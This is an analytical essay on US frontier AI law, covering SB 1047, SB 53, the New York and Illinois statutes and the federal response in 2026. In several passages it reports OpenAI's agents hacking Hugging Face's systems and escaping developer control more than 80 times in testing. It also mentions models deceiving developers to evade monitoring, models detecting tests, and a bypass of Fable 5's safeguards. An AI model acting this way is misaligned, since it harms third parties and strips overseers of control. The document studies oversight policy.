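Several of the amendments resembled requests from Anthropic. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) had told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as written. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, and Anthropic had found many ambiguities in its own safety framework when first applying it. The company wanted the state to require developers to publish a safety protocol and to punish false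 statements about it, but not to dictate its contents. A developer would share liability if its poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Like any liability scheme, this would deter a developer only up to the value of its assets.

Wiener dropped the new division and narrowed the penalties, but kept the checks on cloud customers, the 72-hour deadline and injunctions before harm. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". It described the protocols as flexible policies whose details each company would decide. When Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, the narrower bill that followed, it criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier effort, a phrase that fits the bill of July 2024 better than the one Newsom vetoed.

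### Supporters and opponents

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored the bill with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, a group critical of large technology companies. The center had published the one-sentence statement on extinction the year before. Bengio, Hinton and Elon Musk supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies.

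The risk of human extinction was part of the official case for the bill. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis with a letter from current and former AI company employees, who warned that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction. The committee called the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" in the face of that danger. It also said the bill dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

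Wiener usually argued from smaller and more familiar disasters. He told KQED that people were already trying to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make this easier. "It's not science fiction at all," he said. ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that he also called the bill a "commonsense measure" that wrote companies' existing commitments into law. The bill's text is closer to Wiener's argument than to the committee's. Its findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks but not extinction, and only the clause on models acting with little oversight deals with loss of control. Someone who thought extinction impossible could still have supported every duty in the bill. However, the argument that companies would be unable to pay for the harm they cause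 does not apply to a large developer when the damage is $500 million.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She said it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes and lost jobs, and pointed out that the tests and standards needed for compliance did not yet exist. Her criticism of the bill's emphasis is a fairer description of the committee's analysis than of the bill. Her point about the missing tests and standards is harder to answer, although reasonable care requires only what is feasible at the time.

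SB 1047 did not address the present harms on Lofgren's list, but it was one of many AI bills that year. Newsom signed 17 others on subjects such as deepfakes and data transparency, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). AB 2930, a bill on automated decisions, failed in the state Senate in August.

Seven other California Democrats in Congress joined Lofgren in asking for a veto, and Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill separately. The best-known academic critic was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who wrote that the bill would harm American innovation. Fortune (2024) noted that her AI start-up had raised $230 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also predicted less innovation and investment. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called for the state to regulate misuse rather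 than the development of models.

ThePrint reported that Google and Meta expressed concern and that OpenAI said AI regulation was a federal matter. Only fifteen months earlier, Altman had suggested to the US Senate a licensing requirement, which SB 1047 didn't include. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained in September of liability "regardless of culpability". That was inaccurate by then, because a developer that took reasonable care would not have broken the law.

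### What the polls asked

Both sides claimed that voters agreed with them. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours stricter regulation, polled Californians for its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). It later wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and reported the answers in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Rosenblatt (2024) reported a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. A co-sponsor of the bill commissioned a national survey, which Economic Security Project Action announced in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

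| Poll | What respondents read | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic Security Project Action, September, United States | Companies must test for "catastrophic harm to society" and add "reasonable safeguards". No argument against. | 80% (sign it) | Not stated |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits. Opponents fear harm to open-source AI and concentrated power; supporters fear cyberattacks and biological weapons. | 62% | 25% |
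| AIPI, July | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophes if a company "did not take appropriate precautions". Arguments from both sides. | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | A new agency, and fines on "small startup companies" that ignore "orders from state bureaucrats". Companies might leave. No argument in favour. | 28% | 46% |

Rosenblatt's question was misleading as well as one-sided. Respondents read that small start-ups might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines", but the bill applied only to companies that spent tens of millions on training. Just before this question, they had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The national survey was one-sided in the other direction, and most of its respondents did not live in California.

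The poll written with Ball is the best guide to public opinion, though its later questions show how easily answers changed. At first, support led by 62 to 25 per cent. When respondents weighed fuller arguments, including the view that laws should focus on current harms, the supporters' side led by 54 to 28. The lead shrank to 48 to 33 when they saw which politicians, newspapers and scientists were on each side. In AIPI's July survey, 34 per cent were unsure whether Newsom should sign. Most Californians probably favoured the idea of the bill, but many had no firm opinion on the bill itself. AIPI's *Poll* on Anthropic's proposed changes found little demand to weaken the bill, with 23 per cent wanting it less strict.

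### The open-weight objection

Critics said the bill would stop developers from releasing advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download, because developers would be responsible for copies they can't recall.

Part of this fear concerned the shutdown duty. Lofgren wrote on 7 August that "kill switches" would destroy the businesses built around AI models, since no entrepreneur would build on a system that its developer could turn off. But the final bill defined a full shutdown as stopping training and stopping the models and copies "controlled by a developer", which excluded copies downloaded to someone else's computer. The June version had listed only "a covered model", which gave the fear some basis, although the Assembly committee was already assuring open-source developers that the duty did not extend to downloaded copies. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) did not repeat the point when they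 wrote again after the amendments. Cloud operators, however, still had to be able to shut down everything their largest customers were running, which could include downloaded models.

The liability argument was stronger. Suppose two companies have the same model, which could help a novice make a pathogen if its safeguards failed. One company sells access through an API, monitors for suspicious requests, and can fix a weakness the day it learns of it. The other publishes the weights, so a user can fine-tune a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the company can't prevent this. A duty of reasonable care might allow the first release but not the second. The difference was deliberate, since Wiener's bill required developers' tests to account for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

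Several limits kept this from reaching most open-source work. No known model had yet passed the threshold in 2024. Someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties as a developer. The original developer was responsible only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm. Calvin explains that a model would not have met this test if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The bill was also carelessly drafted. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap modifications that people worried about most.

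Small companies risked losing their supply of free models, because Meta might have stopped publishing its largest ones rather than take the legal risk. The members of Congress who wrote to Newsom said it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products", Roll Call reported. The bill did not demand complete control. But tests can't reliably show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so a company that earns nothing from downloads and can't undo a mistaken release has good reason to withhold even a harmless model. Newsom said on 17 September that he feared a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to the law firm Covington. Lawrence Lessig, a co-founder of Creative Commons, instead expected safer open models to attract more developers.

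Lofgren and Eshoo also doubted that the bill would work, because a model released in another state would reach California over the internet anyway. They preferred federal controls on the physical materials for weapons, which are worthwhile but do nothing against cyberattacks. They could also point to a July 2024 report in which a Commerce Department agency concluded that the government should monitor open models but not yet restrict them. That advice was based on the evidence available at the time, while SB 1047 was mostly about larger, future models.

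So the bill would probably have deprived the public of some harmless open models near the threshold. But if a model could help a novice start a pandemic, the fact that nobody can recall its weights once they are released is a reason to keep them private, whatever the benefits of openness.

### The veto and the size threshold

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill selected models by size. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

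The complaint that the bill ignored how a model is used is fair when a hospital lets a model turn down referrals, because the harm depends on what the hospital does, but not when a model can help make a weapon, because a terrorist won't ask for permission to use it. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that once a developer has built such a model unsafely, nobody can enforce limits on how people use it. The bill also didn't set standards for basic functions. A company whose model answered customers' questions about parcels would have had to show that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but would not have had to show this again for each use.

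Newsom's point about small models was better. SB 1047 took its general threshold from Biden's order but left out the order's far lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds every year, but not the $100 million cost minimum, so a cheap biology model would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it proved. Unlike the European Commission, California's officials could not have designated a model below the threshold.

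Still, there is a good case for using compute as the first filter. Developers can estimate it early, and a compute threshold spares universities and small companies the expense of proving that their models are harmless. The threshold determines only who must run the tests, and any restrictions then depend on the results. Under a rule based on "actual risks", as Newsom wanted, the state would still have to choose whose models to examine first, and it is hard to think of an easier way to do so.

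Newer methods, such as distillation, have weakened this case since the veto. SB 1047 covered copies of a large model, but a distilled model only imitates a large one, so the bill would not have covered it unless its own training passed the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 at a purported cost of about $6 million, though CSIS thinks the full cost of the work leading up to it was much higher. A Michigan bill is meant to cover such models by applying to any that cost more than $5 million if the developer has spent more than $100 million in total over twelve months.

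Developers also get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each question, and training compute doesn't include this work. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore differ widely in what they can do, and a model can become more dangerous when a user pays for more computing time. That extra time still requires chips, so records of large cloud customers, like those SB 1047 would have required, may reveal heavy use that a training threshold misses.

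According to CSIS, in May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The three do not include Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws had alarmed the White House a month earlier. Either Mythos needed less training compute than that, in which case the threshold was too high, or outsiders could not tell how much it had used, in which case the public could not check whether the law applied.

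A size threshold therefore works best when the state can also add dangerous models that fall below it, and the Legislature could have given California that power without abandoning the bill. Newsom instead commissioned a report from a group of experts that included Li. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

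## The disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois

A year after the veto of SB 1047, California enacted a milder law, SB 53. It requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. In SB 53's first year, OpenAI's models attacked another company's systems, and the state concluded that the law had not required a report of the attack. By November 2026 the governor's office was recommending much stricter rules.

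### The reasoning of the California Report

Newsom chose three people to lead the expert review he commissioned after the veto: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under their direction, Bommasani and colleagues wrote The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which came out in June 2025 and takes no position on any particular bill.

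Bommasani and colleagues' main complaint is that outsiders know too little because of "systemic opacity in key areas", including where developers get their data, how they secure and test their models, and what happens after release. Companies have much of this information but don't publish it consistently, and legislators who lack it can't tell which detailed rules would work. They argue that the state should therefore start with laws that make developers disclose what they know and give others a way to check it, and use the results to decide whether stricter rules are justified. This "trust but verify" approach is a response to the evidence dilemma.

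To make checking easier, Bommasani and colleagues suggested safe harbours, which would legally protect independent researchers who test models. They drew on the history of consumer products and energy, where they thought rules had worked best when they used the industry's expertise without simply trusting its claims.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advised the state not to wait for a disaster before acting, and counted simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence too. It warned of "potentially irreversible harms" and noted that experts disagree about how likely they are. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on how likely extinction is, since people who think the danger is exaggerated should also want the information that could prove them right. The report left out AI's effects on jobs and the environment, and didn't try to cover every kind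 of misuse.

### Who must comply with SB 53

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also wrote SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a "light-touch approach" that sought to carry out the California Report's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

California's SB 53, available in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning by the same developer counts towards the total. A company that uses little compute to adapt someone else's frontier model is not a frontier developer, because it has not used that much compute itself. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the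 previous calendar year.

| Duty | Frontier developers below $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Basic facts | Basic facts and risk assessments |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
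| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Face fines under the act's penalty clause | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

Revenue is a poor guide to which companies are "behind the frontier", the smaller ones that legislators wanted to spare. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product yet could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework. Hiding an incident would break the law, but the laboratory could not be fined for it under SB 53's penalty clause.

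### What counts as catastrophic

Under SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
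- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The legislature's findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not extinction.

The definition is narrower than it first looks. It covers only harm from a single incident, so it would probably exclude a fraud in which criminals used a model to take $5,000 from each of 300,000 people, even though the total would be $1.5 billion. It would probably also exclude a hacker using a model to black out a city while directing the model's every step, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only models acting without meaningful oversight. The weapons clause has no such condition. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

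Discrimination and sexual deepfakes are also outside the definition. California deals with many present harms in other statutes. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists laws on companion chatbots, deepfakes, fraud, privacy and workers.

### Frameworks and reports

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law lists ten topics the framework must address, including the developer's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security for model weights and response to incidents. It does not specify what the developer should decide on any of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that developers need only describe "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

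*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, explains that a developer's commitments become legally binding once it has made them. The developer can still change them, but it must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Nothing in the text prohibits a company from loosening its framework, releasing a model under the looser version and publishing the change a few weeks later.

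A developer must publish the transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The system cards that many companies already publish can serve as these reports. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what they removed as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

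A company that uses a model only internally does not have to produce a transparency report. But the framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must keep the summaries confidential.

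### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
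4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception don't count.

When an incident puts people in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

In the first three cases, the harm has already happened. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until someone was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice would require a report within five days. The main reason to protect weights is that thieves can use them later, so a report under California's rule would usually come too late to prevent the harm.

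The special whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

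Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees who qualify for its whistleblower protections. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law, as Kodama and Chen point out, already protects any employee who reports a breach of a statute, including SB 53. But neither law protects an engineer outside the risk team who reports a danger that breaks no law. This gap matters because SB 53 prohibits little, and a company can lawfully release an alarming model if its framework allows it.

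Only the attorney general can seek fines, which depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million each. If the $50 billion firm discussed earlier promised in its framework to take the precaution that could halve its risk, and then skipped it, it would save $1 billion a year. It would have to commit a thousand violations a year, each with the maximum fine, to lose as much. A lawsuit after an accident might cost it more. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, and a broken safety promise would be useful evidence for a victim trying to prove negligence.

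SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold, its requirement to publish safety protocols and its protection for whistleblowers. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement, the annual audits, the checks on cloud customers and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The deadline for reporting incidents went from 72 hours to 15 days. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

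### The differences in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The final bill dropped an earlier draft's requirement for annual outside audits, but it would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

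New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and their frameworks must be more detailed than California requires. Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise quite similar. New York has already opened registration for large frontier developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers.

Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. They could be useful well beyond Illinois, since a developer is unlikely to run a different safety programme in each state.

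California has begun to set rules for AI auditors but does not require audits. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, the blogger Moses (2026) describes two new laws. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations, which developers may hire. If someone later sues a developer, the court can consider the audit, but the audit doesn't settle whether the developer is liable. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register and meet standards of independence.

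### The first year in California

The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports, but most of what the state receives under SB 53 is confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual anonymized summary of incidents by 1 January 2027, and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due on the same date. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported.

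SB 53's first big test was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The closest reporting category is the fourth, deception of the developer, but it covers an escape only if the model used deceptive techniques and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

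Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Bonta says OpenAI also admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of other incidents, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

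The complaint's heading cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 was meant to punish developers that break their own safety policies, but it applies only to the published framework and provides only for fines. Under the older laws, Bonta can also ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models.

These events don't fit well with the California Report's theory that mandatory disclosure would produce the evidence for stricter rules. The public learned of the attack from the companies involved, and the state learned of the 80 other losses of control by investigating. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it discovered its own loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A duty to report incidents within 15 days of discovery does nothing about incidents the developer fails to notice. The state may have learned more from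 the confidential summaries, but nobody outside can check.

The theory was right that evidence would lead to stricter proposals. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Two months later the Governor of California published the resulting recommendations:

- The state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
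- Independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and release.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents.
- Companies would need verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These are only recommendations, but some go further than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would not have given officials the power to limit AI systems that build other AI systems.

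The Carnegie Endowment published a more favourable assessment of SB 53 eight days earlier. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and a dozen co-authors (2026), calls the law "a critical first step" that should not be the last. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, and Cuéllar took part in both, so some of the people who designed the approach were judging it. Their criticisms therefore carry more weight than their praise. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

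### How good are the frameworks?

If a developer's framework is the main source of its duties, the law can only be as strict as the framework. The most detailed evidence on how strict these frameworks are is from December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

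Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. A company at the median could therefore triple its score by copying what others had already promised.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
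| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Treating them, for example with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, meaning who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. All scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a way to measure severity. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do. Many used phrases such as "may consider", even about pausing development. Several judged their risks relative to those of competitors, so these companies could all become less careful together without breaking their promises. Some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear explanation.

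A low score doesn't show that a company is careless, because Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written down, not what they did. They also admit that scoring involves judgment, and that AI risk management is young compared with the industries that supplied the criteria. But SB 53 holds companies to their written promises, so a company can drop a precaution it never promised at any time without breaking the law.

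In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's written claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (their pursuing aims their developers don't want) was low. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed as its best guess, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because it trusted the safeguards or the training. It called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

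METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The published report would therefore have given readers too favourable a view, even though its main conclusion was probably right. Anthropic had the highest score of the twelve companies and let outsiders see unpublished material. Disclosure is likely to be less reliable at companies that scored lower and don't give outsiders this access. This is good evidence for the outside checks that the California Report recommended and that SB 53 leaves to the developer.

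### Promising little

The main objection to these laws is that a company bound only by its own promises can promise very little, and SB 53 may even encourage this. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every model for 20 working days, another promises to "consider external testing as appropriate", and both then give the experts a week. Only the first has broken the law, which gives it a reason to weaken its promise. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, which makes vague wording even safer.

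Because the grading came before the law took effect, it can't show whether companies have since made their promises vaguer. Companies also face pressure not to do so, since customers, employees and investors can compare frameworks, and a company may be embarrassed if its promises are plainly weaker than its rivals'. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies no matter how little a company promises.

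Supporters of disclosure reply that fixed rules would soon be out of date. In 2025 nobody knew how to test reliably for loss of control, and models have since become better at detecting when they are being tested. A statute that prescribed the methods of 2025 might now require developers to spend money on tests of little value, whereas a company can revise its framework in weeks.

But only the companies' part of SB 53 adapts so easily. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law "lacks updateability". The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to key definitions each year but can't make them, and the Office of Emergency Services can't add to the list of reportable incidents. As Moses notes, Californian laws normally take effect in the January after they pass.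 An ordinary bill passed in 2027 therefore wouldn't close the gap exposed in July 2026 until January 2028. An urgent bill could close it sooner but needs two-thirds of the votes. The problem would be worse if SB 53 were copied into federal law, because Congress passes laws far less often than California does. ARI would let federal agencies start a formal process for setting standards and hold companies to them.

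The need for flexibility also varies between parts of a framework. No company scored well on analysing risks, where even the peer ceiling is 39 per cent, so there is a good case for leaving the methods to developers for now. In governance, the peer ceiling is 75 per cent but the median is only 20. Companies can appoint a senior risk officer without any new science, yet the median score on that criterion was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. California could require a senior risk officer, internal audit and a public record of every change to a framework, with little risk that the rules would become obsolete.

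Developers know more than officials about what their models can do, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk of catastrophe other people should have to bear. SB 53 leaves this decision to them, and it is one of the things their frameworks explain worst. The state could set a limit itself and still let each company choose how to show that it complies. Setting a limit would be difficult while the methods for estimating the risk are so poor, but the companies already face the same difficulty, and they also profit from accepting more risk.

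## The incidents of 2026 and the White House's voluntary agreements

While California, New York and Illinois were passing laws on frontier developers, the White House was trying to override state AI laws. Its attitude to the models themselves changed during 2026, after one Anthropic model proved unusually good at finding software flaws and several OpenAI models broke into another company's systems. Without relying on any new law, the administration forced a model off the market for eighteen days in June, and by December it had a voluntary testing programme, a task force and a safety accord with six companies.

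### The position in 2025

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". CSIS picks out two recommendations aimed at the states. Federal agencies would consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI money, and the Federal Communications Commission would examine whether those rules interfered with its work. Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would preempt "cumbersome" state laws.

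The Action Plan nevertheless called for the government to lead in evaluating national security risks from frontier models, and it warned that hostile actors might misuse or steal them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration objected much more to compulsory rules than to testing, and its response to the events of 2026 mostly reflected that distinction.

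### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos to a restricted group. It could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own, so a criminal with access might have used it to do the same. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order that would allow the release of such models only "after they've been proven safe". Bengio and colleagues had wanted to place a similar burden of proof on developers in 2024. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs.

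On 5 May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It could now examine models from five leading developers before release. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) advised the administration to select developers for review rather than individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the computing power it uses.

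Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but called off the ceremony, saying he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The draft would have given the government 90 days with a model. PPC Land attributes the delay to objections from the industry and from Trump's adviser David Sacks. Trump signed a revised order less than two weeks later (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

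The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is dated 2 June. It tells officials to design a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that chooses to take part can:

- ask whether a model it is developing is covered;
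- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners";
- choose those partners together with the government.

Biden's order required developers to report the results of their own tests. Trump's order lets the government test models directly, but only if their developers agree. It is also narrower: Biden's order named biological weapons and the evasion of human control as well as cyberattacks, whereas Trump's would not cover a model that could design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

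The order avoids one weakness of SB 1047 and SB 53 because it selects models by their capabilities rather than their training compute. But the test is secret, so the public can't check which models are covered or why.

The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless thought that a framework "voluntary in form" could come to have mandatory implications, which it did after ten days.

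### The export-control directive

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. On the evening of 12 June the company received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both versions off for all customers.

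The government had not published the letter when lawyers examined the case in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify some software flaws. Anthropic said that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The company has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its claim is specific, and the government had seen the Amazon report and was able to dispute it.

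Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt warning of serious ways to bypass the safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

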